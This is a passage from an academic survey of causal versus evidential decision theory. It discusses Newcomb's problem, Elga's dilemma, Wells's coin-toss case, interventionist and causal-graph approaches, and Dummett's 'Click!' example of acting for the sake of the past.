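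He thinks CDT uses the wrong comparison class. Suppose an oracle says that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. Someone betting on a clay-court match should not rely on the 95% figure. He argues that CDT compares acts by how they do across a range of merely possible worlds, even though the agent already knows how they do in the actual world, the only one where she will collect her winnings.

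### Elga's dilemma and Fusco's reply

Adam Elga, a causal decision theorist, uses Ahmed's cases to pose a dilemma for causal decision theory. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent is confident is true. In the first problem, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. She should surely raise it. In the second problem, let H be the proposition that the past was such that, if D is true, she raises her hand. She gets $1 million if H is true, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the laws of nature in place of the predictor, so a two-boxer must keep her hand down.

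Elga proves that no way of supposing an act can support both choices. Write P_up and P_down for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand or keeps it down. He assumes that no supposition gives any probability to what D rules out. If her hand is up and D is true, H must then be true, so P_up(D) can't be greater than P_up(H). If her hand is down and H is true, D must be false, so P_down(H) can't be greater than P_down(not D). A two-boxer who would keep her hand down however small the extra payment was must also think H no more probable with her hand up than with it down. Putting these together,

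P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D).

But raising her hand in the first problem is the better bet only if P_up(D) is greater than P_down(not D).

Fusco replies that the proof assumes the agent has the same beliefs in both problems. Prizes can change an agent's beliefs by changing what she expects herself to do. The traveller who has to meet Death in Aleppo or Damascus becomes more confident that Death is waiting in Aleppo as she leans towards staying there. If the laws of nature are a kind of predictor, an agent who hears about the million and the thousand may likewise revise her view of what they predict. If she does, the probabilities in the two problems no longer belong in one chain.

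This reveals a gap in the proof, but it helps less with Betting on the Past. Bet 1 is $9 better there at every value of q, so revising the agent's beliefs about Q could not change the recommendation. In that case, a causal decision theorist has to either dispute what depends on what or accept Bet 1.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers liked to taunt two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart. Ahmed thinks the taunt contains a strong argument. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, first sets aside a bad version, that one-boxing is rational because it has the higher expected return. "Expected return" there means evidential value, so the argument assumes EDT. The better version is an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than people who follow CDT, and the best explanation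 is supposed to be that EDT gives better advice.

Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce all answer that the one-boxers were "richly pre-rewarded", as Lewis put it. Wells supports them with a game called Bluecomb, which has the same two boxes, but the million is there only if an observer judged yesterday that the player has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed players happen to take one box and green-eyed players take both. The one-boxers will be far richer, yet each will have given up $1,000, and nobody would take their wealth as a sign of wisdom. Wells thinks that if Newcomb's predictor works by scanning brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have, the predictor is rewarding that property, just as the observer rewards blue eyes.

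An evidentialist can accept this argument's claims about Bluecomb. Players in Bluecomb know the colour of their eyes, so their choices give them no evidence about the million, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Someone facing the brain scanner, however, doesn't know whether she has the property, and her choice is her best evidence. The comparison does establish that wealth alone proves nothing about rationality when the players have different opportunities. The two sides disagree about whether a disposition to one-box is an opportunity, like blue eyes, or the thing under assessment.

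Wells therefore looks for a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT does worse. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying is obviously foolish. A reliable predictor then predicts whether she will pay and sets a light. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and he expects her to pay. In the other two cases, he tosses a coin to decide. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

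With a perfect predictor, the evidential values once she has looked are these.

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, the box must contain the cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off if she were going to pay and the box held the bill. If the light is off and she takes the box free, it must contain the bill. So an evidentialist will pay $3,000 for a box she could have had free, whatever she sees. She can foresee this before she looks, when paying for the box is worth −$2,000 to her and taking it free is worth $1,000, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking. She loses $1,000 a round on average, whereas a follower of CDT looks, takes the box free in either case, and gains $1,000.

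The predictor can't have favoured anyone here, since the coin settled what was in the box before he arrived. Wells concludes that the evidentialist is poorer because she chooses badly. The causal decision theorist does better even though she can't commit herself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free either, so the evidentialist can't blame her result on that inability.

The evidentialist can still argue for paying at the second stage. Among people who see the light on, those who pay leave with more on average than those who don't, and the same is true among people who see it off. Payers end up poorer overall because they see the light on only a quarter of the time, while non-payers see it on three quarters of the time. Anyone who calls paying irrational at that stage must already think that an agent should ignore what her choice indicates about the box. The loss of the fee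 is harder to excuse, because the evidentialist herself thinks her later choice should be prevented and pays the fee to prevent it.

### When the best act changes nothing

Most of these cases need a predictor, or at least an unusual bet. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT also fails in common situations unrelated to Newcomb's problem, in which the best act will not influence the outcome the agent wants. He argues that such an act is never the best one according to EDT.

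A made-up case shows where the difficulty lies. A patient has a 70% chance of recovering if her doctor leaves her alone, and each available drug would reduce that to 50%. The doctor reasons that doing nothing will have no effect on the recovery and that everything else will make it less likely, so he should do nothing. An evidentialist would express "no effect" by saying that P(recovery|do nothing) equals P(recovery). But the plain probability of recovery is an average over what the doctor might do:

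P(recovery) = Σ P(recovery|A) P(A).

If he is 50% likely to prescribe a drug, the overall probability of recovery is 60%. Doing nothing then raises it to 70%, so doing nothing seems to help. The problem is general. An act whose conditional probability equals the average can't be better than all the others, because if some act is below the average, another must be above it.

Evidentialists usually handle misleading correlations by holding their common causes fixed, as when a smoker considers carriers and non-carriers of the gene separately. That doesn't help here, since the same averaging holds within each group. Vassend thinks CDT can represent the doctor's reasoning because it uses causal information as well as the agent's conditional probabilities.

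EDT gives the doctor the right advice, since 70% is more than 50%. An evidentialist could say that a decision theory has to do no more than this, and that the doctor's talk of "influence" is only commentary. Vassend answers that people often have no exact probabilities and decide by inferences like the doctor's, and that a full theory of rational action should capture the reasons for an act as well as the verdict. He adds that if evidentialists may get their probabilities in any way they like, including by causal reasoning, their theory will be no different from CDT. Ahmed could accept the first point as a fact about how people think. The last is more awkward for him, because explaining where the figures of 70% and 50% came from will probably involve saying what the drugs do.

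## Treating choices as interventions in a causal graph

If evidentialists may use causal reasoning to arrive at their probabilities, they might be able to recommend two-boxing without changing their decision rule. Glymour and Meek proposed a way to do this in 1994. In their view, followers of EDT and CDT can both maximise conditional expected utility, and their advice differs because they condition on different events.

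Let D(A) be the agent's decision to do A, as distinct from the act A itself. EDT's usual formula gives V(A). Conditioning on D(A) instead gives

V(D(A)) = Σ P(S|D(A)) u(A,S).

The two values differ only if the decision and the act provide different evidence about the states. Glymour and Meek thought that causal decision theorists regard a decision as an intervention on the act, while evidentialists do not. On this view, the dispute is about what happens when people decide, not about how they should choose. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern (2019) notes that Glymour and Meek took no stand on whether agents should see themselves as intervening.

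If decisions are interventions, the agent should expect to be better off deciding to take both boxes. Two-boxers would then no longer have to reject the truism that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off.

### Open and blocked paths

The proposal depends on the Causal Markov Condition, the axiom that each variable in a causal graph is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. In the smoking gene graph, the gene is the only direct cause of cancer and smoking is not an effect of cancer, so the axiom implies that smoking and cancer are independent given the gene. The axiom applies only to graphs that include every common cause of any two of their variables. A graph of smoking and cancer that omitted the gene would violate it.

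An equivalent test uses paths. A path is any chain of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The axiom implies that two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked, which depends on the variables along the way:

- In X → M → Y and X ← M → Y, the path is open at M until someone learns the value of M. The gene blocks the path between smoking and cancer in this way.
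- In X → M ← Y, the two arrows meet at M, which is then a "collider". The path is blocked at M until someone learns the value of M, or of something that M causes.

The barometer shows why colliders behave differently. Suppose a visitor sometimes pushes the needle to "low", without regard to the weather. Her finger and the air pressure both affect the reading, so the reading is a collider between them. Whether she pushed the needle is evidence about the pressure only once we know the reading. Using the earlier figures, someone who sees a low reading and knows that nobody touched the needle should be about 83% confident that the pressure is low. If he knows that the visitor pushed it, he should be only 20% confident, the same as if he had not seen the reading.

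In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition causes both the prediction and her choice. We can add an intervention to this graph as another cause of her choice. Nothing else in the graph causes the intervention, and it affects other things only through her choice.

| Path to the prediction | Open or blocked? |
|---|---|
| Intervention → choice ← disposition → prediction | Blocked, because the choice is a collider |
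| Intervention → choice → winnings ← prediction | Blocked, because the winnings are a collider |
| Choice ← disposition → prediction | Open |
| Choice → winnings ← prediction | Blocked, because the winnings are a collider |

Both paths from the intervention are blocked, so the intervention is independent of the prediction. The choice itself has an open path to the prediction, through the disposition, and this is why conditioning on taking one box gives $990,000. If the agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, conditioning on her intervention gives

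V(D(one box)) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

V(D(both boxes)) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

She should therefore take both boxes by EDT's rule. She learns nothing about her disposition by conditioning on the intervention, even though she learns what she will choose and her choice is a collider. This is because the intervention overrides her disposition's influence on the choice, just as the visitor's finger overrides the pressure's influence on the needle.

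An agent facing a good predictor has little reason to think that she is intervening. Suppose he predicts one-boxing half of the time. He will then be right about only half of the people who intervene, because their choices are independent of his predictions. If he is right about 99% of people overall, at most 2% of them can have intervened. Stern (2024), in *The Chances of Choices*, explains that an interventionist two-boxer can respond that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, however likely it is.

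This response works only if interventions are things that agents do, but the technical definition does not guarantee this. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in an agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. The fluctuations are independent of her disposition, so they count as interventions on her choice. But she has no control over them, and the winnings of people whose muscles twitched are a poor guide to what she should decide. A causal graph can show that something affects an act from outside, but we need a further account of agency to identify which of these outside causes are decisions.

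### Agents who are unsure of the graph

Pearl gets the same advice by removing arrows from the graph instead of adding an intervention to it. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, gives Pearl's rule as

U(A) = Σ P(O|do(A)) u(O),

where O ranges over the outcomes, each of which includes the act. Christopher Hitchcock also accepts that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends the approach to decisions that involve crystal balls or time travellers. Hitchcock also recommends what he calls "causal decision metatheory". Before arguing about a decision problem, people should use a causal model to make explicit what they assume about its causal structure and what question they are asking. Evidentialists could follow this advice too. Two people who disagree about whether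 to smoke may have different graphs in mind, and drawing them would reveal this.

Pearl's rule needs a causal model, but people are often unsure which model is correct. Stern's "interventionist decision theory", which he published in 2017, is designed for them. It keeps Lewis's formula but replaces his dependency hypotheses with causal hypotheses. Each causal hypothesis K consists of a graph and a set of objective chances that obey the Causal Markov Condition on that graph. Schwarz spells out the resulting rule as

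U(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(O|do(A),K) u(O),

where the first sum is over the causal hypotheses and the second is over the outcomes. The agent works out how well an intervention would turn out if each hypothesis were true, and then averages the results using her confidence in each hypothesis.

Suppose, for example, that a smoker doesn't know whether the gene causes smoking or smoking damages the gene. With the earlier utilities, smoking is better by 1 if the gene causes smoking, and worse by about 1.4 if smoking damages the gene. If p is her confidence that the gene causes smoking, she should smoke when

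p × 1 > (1 − p) × 1.4,

which is when p is more than about 58%. Both hypotheses predict the same cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers, so a follower of EDT who relied on those rates would give up smoking whatever p was.

Stern offers his theory partly as an improvement on Lewis's. Joyce objected that people can't think about anything as detailed as a dependency hypothesis. A causal hypothesis can be limited to the few variables that matter to a decision, as long as it includes their common causes. Lewis could use simpler counterfactuals instead, such as "if I smoked, I would get cancer". But Ellery Eells objected that a theory based on counterfactuals would give the right advice for the wrong reason. A smoker ignores the gene because she can't control it, and she can know this without a theory of what "would" means.

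Schwarz thinks the interventions in Stern's formula are unnecessary. The million is already in the box or not when the agent chooses, so he suggests using one hypothesis on which its chance of being there is 1 and another on which it is 0. On either hypothesis, her choice can't be evidence about the million. Lewis's formula then recommends taking both boxes even if she conditions on the ordinary act, and it does not matter whether she can intervene.

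Stern uses a different notion of chance because he wants causal models to represent correlations between past and present events, such as a disposition and a later choice. A past event whose chance is already 0 or 1 can't be correlated with anything. A causal decision theorist can therefore either adopt Schwarz's hypotheses and do without interventions, or keep the correlations in the model and use interventions to remove them from the decision.

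### Can intervening be a kind of conditioning?

Pearl's do(A) replaces the original probability distribution with a new one, so P(O|do(A)) is not a conditional probability in the original distribution, although it is written like one. Glymour and Meek's account has a similar problem, because their intervention variable has an extra value for "no intervention", which they treat as its actual value. Stern points out that every intervention might then have a probability of zero, so that conditioning on one would mean dividing by zero. He thinks this would be a serious departure from EDT, because the agent would be considering a hypothetical act rather than one she might actually perform.

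Franz Huber tries to close the gap between the two operations. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, starts from models whose equations leave nothing to chance once the "exogenous" variables are given. These are the variables that nothing else in the model causes. Let a context c be a full specification of their values. If someone observes that x is true, her new probability for y is

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,c) P(c|x).

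If x has been made true by an intervention, it is

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,c) P(c).

Both sums use the conditional probability of y given x and c. Huber interprets the second as conditioning on x while staying in the same context, whatever it is. He thinks the agent has more evidence in the second case, because she knows both that x is true and that it was made true. Rudolf Carnap held that people should take all their evidence into account. Huber concludes that if an agent's evidence includes the fact that she brings about her own act, Glymour and Meek's version of CDT is a kind of EDT.

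The formula also has a practical advantage, since using it requires knowing which variables are exogenous but not which of the others cause which. Huber adds that the resulting decision theory, unlike Stern's 2017 theory, gives the same advice however the agent divides up the possible states of the world.

However, the second sum weights each context by P(c), not P(c|x), so it gives the probability of y conditional on the agent's making x true only if making x true is no evidence about the context. An evidentialist one-boxer who thinks her decisions are evidence about her disposition will reject that assumption, and she has no mathematical reason to accept it.

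Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, identifies a single proposition for the agent to condition on, roughly that whatever would be true if an intervention made x true is in fact true. To ensure this proposition has positive probability, Huber assigns some probability to worlds in which the model's equations fail. Ahmed's soft determinist could not do this if the model included the laws that determine how her hand moves, because she is certain that they hold.

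Huber's result shows that interventions have a place in an evidentialist's theory, because if she learns that she is intervening, she has evidence that she should use. But the result doesn't establish that she is intervening when she chooses.

### Independent chances and correlated beliefs

Even an agent who is certain that her choice is an intervention may treat it as evidence about things it doesn't affect. Stern raised this problem in his 2017 paper and returned to it in *The Chances of Choices* (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, published online in 2024). He argues that the Causal Markov Condition applies to objective chances, not to an agent's credences.

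His example involves two weather forecasters. One gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai on the same day. The other gives a 40% chance of each. Both forecasters treat the two events as independent, and you know that one of them is right about the chances but have no idea which. Your credence in bad air should be 60%. You then look out of your window in New Orleans and see rain. This makes it twice as likely that the first forecaster is right as that the second is, so your credence in bad air should rise to

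2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

The rain has no causal connection with the air in Shanghai, but it is evidence about which forecaster to trust.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is certain that her decision is an intervention and that it has no causal connection with the prediction. She is equally confident in two hypotheses about the chances. On H1, the chance that she will decide to take one box and the chance that the opaque box is full are both 80%. On H2, both chances are 20%. Her decision and the contents of the box are independent on each hypothesis, so she multiplies the chances to fill in the first two rows of this table. The last row is the average of the first two.

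| | One box, full | One box, empty | Both boxes, full | Both boxes, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| H2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Her credence | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Her credence that the box is full is 0.5. Given that she decides to take one box, it is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, and given that she decides to take both, it is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32. So

V(D(one box)) = 0.68 × $1,000,000 = $680,000

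V(D(both boxes)) = 0.32 × $1,001,000 + 0.68 × $1,000 = $321,000.

Under EDT's rule, she should take one box even though she conditions on an intervention. Her decision is evidence for H1, and if H1 is true, the box is probably full. A causal decision theorist will say that this is just another way of managing the news, since her decision has no effect on which hypothesis is true.

Stern (2017) avoids the problem by calculating the value of each option separately under each hypothesis. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under both H1 and H2, and her decision does not change the weight she gives either hypothesis. On his theory, one box is therefore worth $500,000 and both boxes are worth $501,000. But this calculation uses Lewis's weights, so the two camps no longer share a rule. Schwarz concludes that Glymour and Meek were wrong to explain the whole disagreement by whether acts are interventions.

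Stern rejects one possible defense of Glymour and Meek, that the agent has left a common cause out of her graph. He argues that things with a common cause normally have correlated chances, whereas the two events here are independent under both hypotheses. He adds that the forecasters' example would work just as well with the winner of the next football World Cup in place of the air in Shanghai. The agent's uncertainty about the two events' chances connects them but doesn't cause either one.

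Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu had earlier suggested a different defence, in which an agent who is unsure about the chances can keep the candidate distributions as a set instead of averaging them. The rows for H1 and H2 each obey the Causal Markov Condition, and only the averaged row violates it. Stern agrees that this is sometimes reasonable, but he thinks averaging is reasonable too. Someone who is 50% confident that a coin is fair and 50% confident that it has two heads may surely be 75% confident that it will land heads. He adds that even most defenders of imprecise credences agree that an agent with definite credences in the candidates should average them. Zhang and his colleagues wrote that they had not yet decided what to say about such an agent.

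### Choices that the chances do not favour

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to save Glymour and Meek's proposal by adding a condition on what counts as a genuine choice. The agent's decision was evidence for H1 in the example only because H1 made that decision more likely than H2 did. Suppose instead that every hypothesis gives her decision D the same chance, d. Then

P(D and full) = Σ P(H) × d × P(full|H) = d × P(full).

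Since P(D) is also d, her decision is independent of what is in the box, even in her own credences. If she had an 80% chance of deciding on one box under either hypothesis, for example, that decision would leave her credence that the box is full at 0.5. EDT's rule would then favour taking both boxes by $1,000.

Stern considers two conditions that would guarantee this. "Chance Transparency" requires the agent to be certain of the chance of each of her options. "Chance Indifference" requires all her options to have the same chance, so if there are two, each has a 50% chance. An agent who believes that she satisfies Chance Indifference also satisfies Chance Transparency.

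Chance Transparency is enough for Newcomb's problem. Stern connects it with the view of some philosophers of action that people know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. But that kind of knowledge seems to fall short of what he needs, because someone may know that she is reaching for one box without knowing whether the chance that she would do so was 50% or 80%.

Stern is more interested in Chance Indifference, which he thinks can also handle exotic evidence, such as an oracle's report about the outcome of the choice. The condition has some appeal as a description of freedom, because, he suggests, a choice would not be fully yours if the chances already favoured one option. It also makes a genuine choice resemble the coin toss in Price's test, although Stern requires only that the chances be equal, not that the agent choose at random.

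Chance Indifference may seem naive, as Stern acknowledges, because people usually come to a decision with upbringing, genes and personality already making some choices more likely than others. An interventionist could reply that a smoker's habit affects what she will do if she doesn't stop to decide, and that the chances are equal when she does decide. But good reasons also make choices more likely. A parent deciding whether to pull her child out of a pond has almost no chance of deciding against it, and few people would say that this leaves her without a genuine choice. Similarly, anyone who reliably follows CDT is very likely to decide to take both boxes. Stern wants the chances to be equal immediately before the agent settles what to do, when she may already have thought through her reasons. Under that condition, the advice to take both boxes would not apply to the people most certain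 to follow it.

Stern claims that interventionists need a condition like this to reach CDT's verdicts using EDT's rule, but he does not insist that the condition is true. He accepts that someone might reject it as a false account of human choice, and thinks this could start a new argument against CDT's recommendations. The argument would have no force against a causal decision theorist who uses Lewis's formula or Stern's own 2017 theory, because both recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem whatever the chances of her choices. She would have to give up the idea that she and the evidentialist follow the same rule, though.

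## Whether causation or rational choice comes first

A causal decision theorist who keeps a decision rule of her own has to explain why choice should follow causes. The agency theory seems to explain this by describing causes as things an agent could use to get what she wants. But that makes rational choice more basic than causation, and most people understand CDT as treating causation as more basic. Price and Liu call the question of which comes first the Euthyphro question, after Plato's dialogue, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. An objectivist thinks it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, while a subjectivist thinks A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B.

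Critics say the agency theory is circular in two ways. They argue that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, and that an agency theorist can't use CDT to define causes in terms of rational choice because CDT defines rational choice in terms of causes.

### Learning what it is to bring something about

Menzies and Price's 1993 definition of a cause seems circular, because it relies on the idea of bringing something about, and to bring something about is to cause it. They accepted that, on their analysis, a person must understand agency before she can understand causation, but they denied that she needs a causal concept to understand agency. They claimed that people learn what bringing about is from their own experience of "doing one thing and thence achieving another", just as a child can learn what "looks red" means by noticing what samples have in common. In each experience of this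 kind, a person acts, wants some later event, and believes that her act makes it more probable.

Woodward objected that Menzies and Price treat the concept of cause as derived from conscious experiences, when much causal learning consists of acquiring skills and habits. Price replied that they used "experience" as employers do when they ask for teaching experience, meaning having taught rather than having watched others teach.

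That answers Woodward, but the samples can also include acts that achieved nothing. Suppose Coco gives up chocolate because he wants to avoid a migraine and thinks that abstaining makes one less likely, and no migraine comes. His case fits the description, yet he has prevented nothing. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing where the lights change on a timer fits it too. Someone who learned from samples like these would acquire a concept that covers lucky sequences as well as causes. A teacher could leave out the bad samples only if she already knew which acts had achieved something. "Looks red" is easier to teach, because a white tie under a red lamp does look red. The equivalent for agency would be "seems to bring about", and a theory that started there would have to say, without using causal terms, when things are as they seem.

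Price distinguishes several things people might want from the theory. Someone who asks what a world must contain for there to be causes in it will learn little from hearing that it must contain agents. Price compares this to making bricks out of a special kind of brick, and says that learning from samples doesn't help. He thinks the 1993 reply does work as part of an analysis of the concept, which is what the paper offered. His later anthropological project requires only that early humans were agents, not that they thought of themselves as agents. An anthropologist can use causal words to describe how they came to have causal words, just as she can use colour words to describe how they learned to say "red" when they saw tomatoes.

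This removes the circle by giving up the definition. It also lets Price treat human action as one ordinary causal process among others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agency theorist who wants a reduction apparently has to treat human action as a fundamental feature of the world, separate from such processes.

Someone who only wants a foundation for CDT may not mind losing the reduction. But she does need the theory to establish which choices are rational, and a history of causal concepts can't do that. One-boxers and two-boxers share that history, so an anthropologist could explain how both groups came to talk about causes without having a view on which of them chooses rationally.

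### Defining causes by choices and choices by causes

Take an agent who cares only about B. The agency theory and CDT then make these two claims:

A causes B if and only if she should choose A.

She should choose A if and only if A causes B.

Both claims may be true, but she can't work out from them alone what causes what. Suppose she wants to know whether smoking causes cancer. Under CDT, she has a reason to abstain in order to avoid cancer if and only if smoking causes it. Under the agency theory, smoking causes cancer if and only if she has that reason. Both claims are therefore consistent with either answer.

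Menzies's version of the agency theory risks this circle because he wanted his decision theory to agree with CDT. To avoid it, he would begin with objective chances, use them to work out which choices are rational, and then use those choices to define causes. The gene calculation that gave 0.185 for either choice didn't mention causes, but it used the chances at the moment of choice. Before the smoker was conceived, the chance that she would have the gene was 0.3, and the conditional chance of cancer was 0.334 if she smoked and 0.094 if she didn't. Those are objective conditional chances too, and an agent who relied on them would give up smoking.

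The natural reason for her to use the later chances is that by the time she chooses, she can no longer affect whether she has the gene, and that reason is causal. Menzies could say instead that rational agents simply treat the past as settled. His theory would then not be circular, but it would rule out acting for the sake of the past without explaining why, which was the complaint against Hume's definition.

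Dominance is no better as a starting point. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, argues that dominance gives the rational prescription in Newcomb's problem, and that the problem is therefore a counterexample to Richard Jeffrey's theory, the classic version of EDT. But as the case of the student and her exam showed, an agent must know what her acts affect before she can rely on dominance, even though "choose the act that is better in every state" sounds free of causal notions.

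Price avoids the circle by starting from EDT. Evidence determines which choice is rational, and rational choice determines what counts as a cause. This works only if an agent can assess her evidence without knowing the causes. Price and Liu's answer about the smoking gene suggests how she might do this. A researcher could establish by counting, without using the word "cause", that people who give up smoking to avoid cancer still get it as often as smokers do.

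In practice, most people would predict the result without counting, because they know that giving up a habit doesn't change anyone's genes, which is a causal claim that nobody disputes. Price's way of avoiding circularity therefore depends on frequencies that people could observe or already agree about, and in Newcomb's problem those frequencies favor the one-boxers.

A causal decision theorist who avoids the circle as Price does, by explaining causation in terms of rational choice, can still say that rational agents choose what they believe will cause the results they want. In ordinary cases, she can also use her causal knowledge to work out what to expect from each act. But she can no longer defend a disputed choice by citing causes. If she and an evidentialist disagree about Newcomb's problem, they must settle which choice is rational before they can say whether it affects the prediction.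 Price thinks that taking one box is rational if the predictor truly sees the future. An orthodox two-boxer who accepted his account would therefore be basing her theory on a view that supports her opponent's choice.

### Decision-theoretic causation

One reason to take the subjectivist order of explanation seriously doesn't involve predictors. Hitchcock (1996) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation* that probabilistic theories of causation and of rational decision have the same problem with misleading correlations. Both solve it by dividing the possibilities into carefully chosen groups and looking at the probabilities within each.

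Let K range over these groups, such as people with the gene and people without it. A simple theory of this kind counts A as a cause of B when, for every K,

P(B|A&K) > P(B|not A&K).

Now take an agent who assigns a value of 1 to B and 0 to its absence. By Lewis's formula,

U(A) − U(not A) = Σ P(K) [P(B|A&K) − P(B|not A&K)].

The causal test and the choice between acts involve the same comparison. If A raises the probability of B in every group, someone who wants B should choose A however she divides her confidence among the groups. Conversely, if she should choose A however she divides her confidence, A must raise the probability of B in every group, since she might be certain that she belongs to any one of them. The causal test therefore picks out the acts that someone who wants B should choose whatever she believes about which group she belongs to.

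One explanation of the similarity, which the name "causal decision theory" suggests, is that the theory of causation comes first, and decision theory has this structure because it is about the effects an agent can expect from her acts. Hitchcock asks where the theory of causation would then get its structure. He explores the prospects for what he calls "decision-theoretic causation", which would explain that structure using a conceptually prior decision theory.

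The hard part of such a project is choosing the groups. Suppose smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs. Say 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar, and 30% of people with tar and 5% of people without it get cancer. Then 27.5% of smokers get cancer, compared with 7.5% of non-smokers. But if we sort people by whether they have tar, smokers and non-smokers in each group get cancer equally often, and smoking looks harmless. The groups must therefore hold fixed the gene in the earlier example but not the tar in this one. The obvious rule is to hold fixed the other causes of cancer but not the effects of smoking. That rule relies on facts about causation, so a decision theory that is supposed to come before causation can't use it.

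Lewis's dependency hypotheses don't help, because they already describe what depends causally on what. Price's distinction between what a deliberator could find out before choosing and what she couldn't is more promising. A smoker could in principle take a genetic test before she decides, but she couldn't find tar from cigarettes she hasn't smoked yet. The distinction classifies the gene and the tar correctly without mentioning causes, at least when nobody can see the future.

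### Saying "Click!"

In 1954 Dummett invented a case for which ordinary causal knowledge gives little guidance. For several months, a man says "Click!" before opening each envelope that comes in the post, and none of them contains a bill. He can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying "Click!"

An opponent might argue that the word is useless if the envelope already contains a bill and unnecessary if it doesn't. Dummett answered that the man might think that speaking today prevents anyone from having sent him a bill yesterday, rather than that it turns bills into letters from friends. Dummett granted that if the man had looked inside before he spoke, he would have found no bill, but it doesn't follow that a bill is equally likely whether he speaks or stays silent.

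Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging the man two pence each time he speaks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a quarter of the envelopes he opens in silence contain bills, and that each bill costs him 240 pence (a pound in 1954).

| | No bill in the envelope | Bill in the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Click!" | −2 | −242 |
| Say nothing | 0 | −240 |

Silence is better by two pence in each column. If the word has no effect on what is in the envelope, CDT therefore recommends silence. But

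V(say "Click!") = −2

V(say nothing) = 0.25 × (−240) = −60,

and EDT recommends speaking. Over a hundred letters, a man who always speaks will pay 200 pence, and a man who never does will pay about 6,000.

Dummett changed his mind about how to describe the case. In 1954 he held that a cause starts a process that leads to its effect, so that nothing can cause an earlier event. He called the relation between the word and the envelope "quasi-causal". By 1964, in "Bringing About the Past", he had dropped the "quasi" and was writing about backward causation. Under the new description, CDT, like EDT, implies that the man should pay his tuppence. Dummett thought throughout that it could make sense to act for the sake of something earlier.

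Some objectivists could agree with him. Months of success with no other explanation might persuade them that the word really affects yesterday's post, in whatever sense of "affect" they prefer, and they could then recommend saying it. The case is a problem for objectivists whose criterion of causation rules out such an effect.

### A dilemma for the objectivist

Suppose an objectivist says that a cause is never later than its effect. By this criterion, the word doesn't keep bills out of the envelope. But she has to explain why a rational person should let the order of two events decide whether he pays two pence to avoid an average loss of sixty. Price and Liu think replacing the criterion won't help. If she instead requires a continuous process between cause and effect, they can imagine a reliable correlation that lacks one but still seems worth using.

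Suppose she says instead that a cause is whatever it would be rational to use as a means. She can then easily explain why causes matter to choice. But she and Dummett disagree about whether it is rational to say "Click!", so they can't use her criterion to decide whether the word is a cause until they have settled that. Price and Liu call this "an equation with too many variables". She also can't appeal to Nancy Cartwright's argument that people need causal laws to distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones, because she and Dummett disagree about whether paying for the word is an effective strategy.

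Price and Liu call the problem Dummett's Dilemma, though Dummett never stated it. They add that someone who defines causation by rational choice will presumably have to rely on the evidentialist's account of rational choice, because any causal account would be circular. But she could instead adopt a rule that treats everything earlier than the choice as settled, as Menzies might. This rule avoids the circularity because it refers to time instead of causes, and under it the man should save his money. She would then have to explain why time should matter so much, though, and she faced the same question about the criterion that causes are never later than their effects.

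She might try to avoid the problem by appealing to what would have happened if the man had kept quiet. She may say that there would still have been no bill, and he would have been tuppence richer. Dummett discussed a similar exchange in the 1980s. A psychologist puts £1,000 in each of two boxes for people he expects to open only one, and £10 in each for people he expects to open both. Smith opens both and gets £20. When Jones calls him a fool, Smith answers that he would have got only £10 if he had opened one box. Jones replies that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each.

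Dummett thought that Smith was arguably closer to the normal use of such sentences, but that this didn't make it foolish for Jones to open one box. Price and Liu think he dismissed the normal use too easily. Perhaps, as we ordinarily understand rationality, nobody should do something if she knows in advance that she would have done better by acting differently. In that case, Dummett can't ignore what would have happened and still claim to know what is rational. Price and Liu would rather have Jones insist that his own claim is true and ask Smith what makes it false. If Smith answers that we must imagine the past staying the same, Jones can ask why someone who wants money should choose by imagining that.

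### Taking the link as basic

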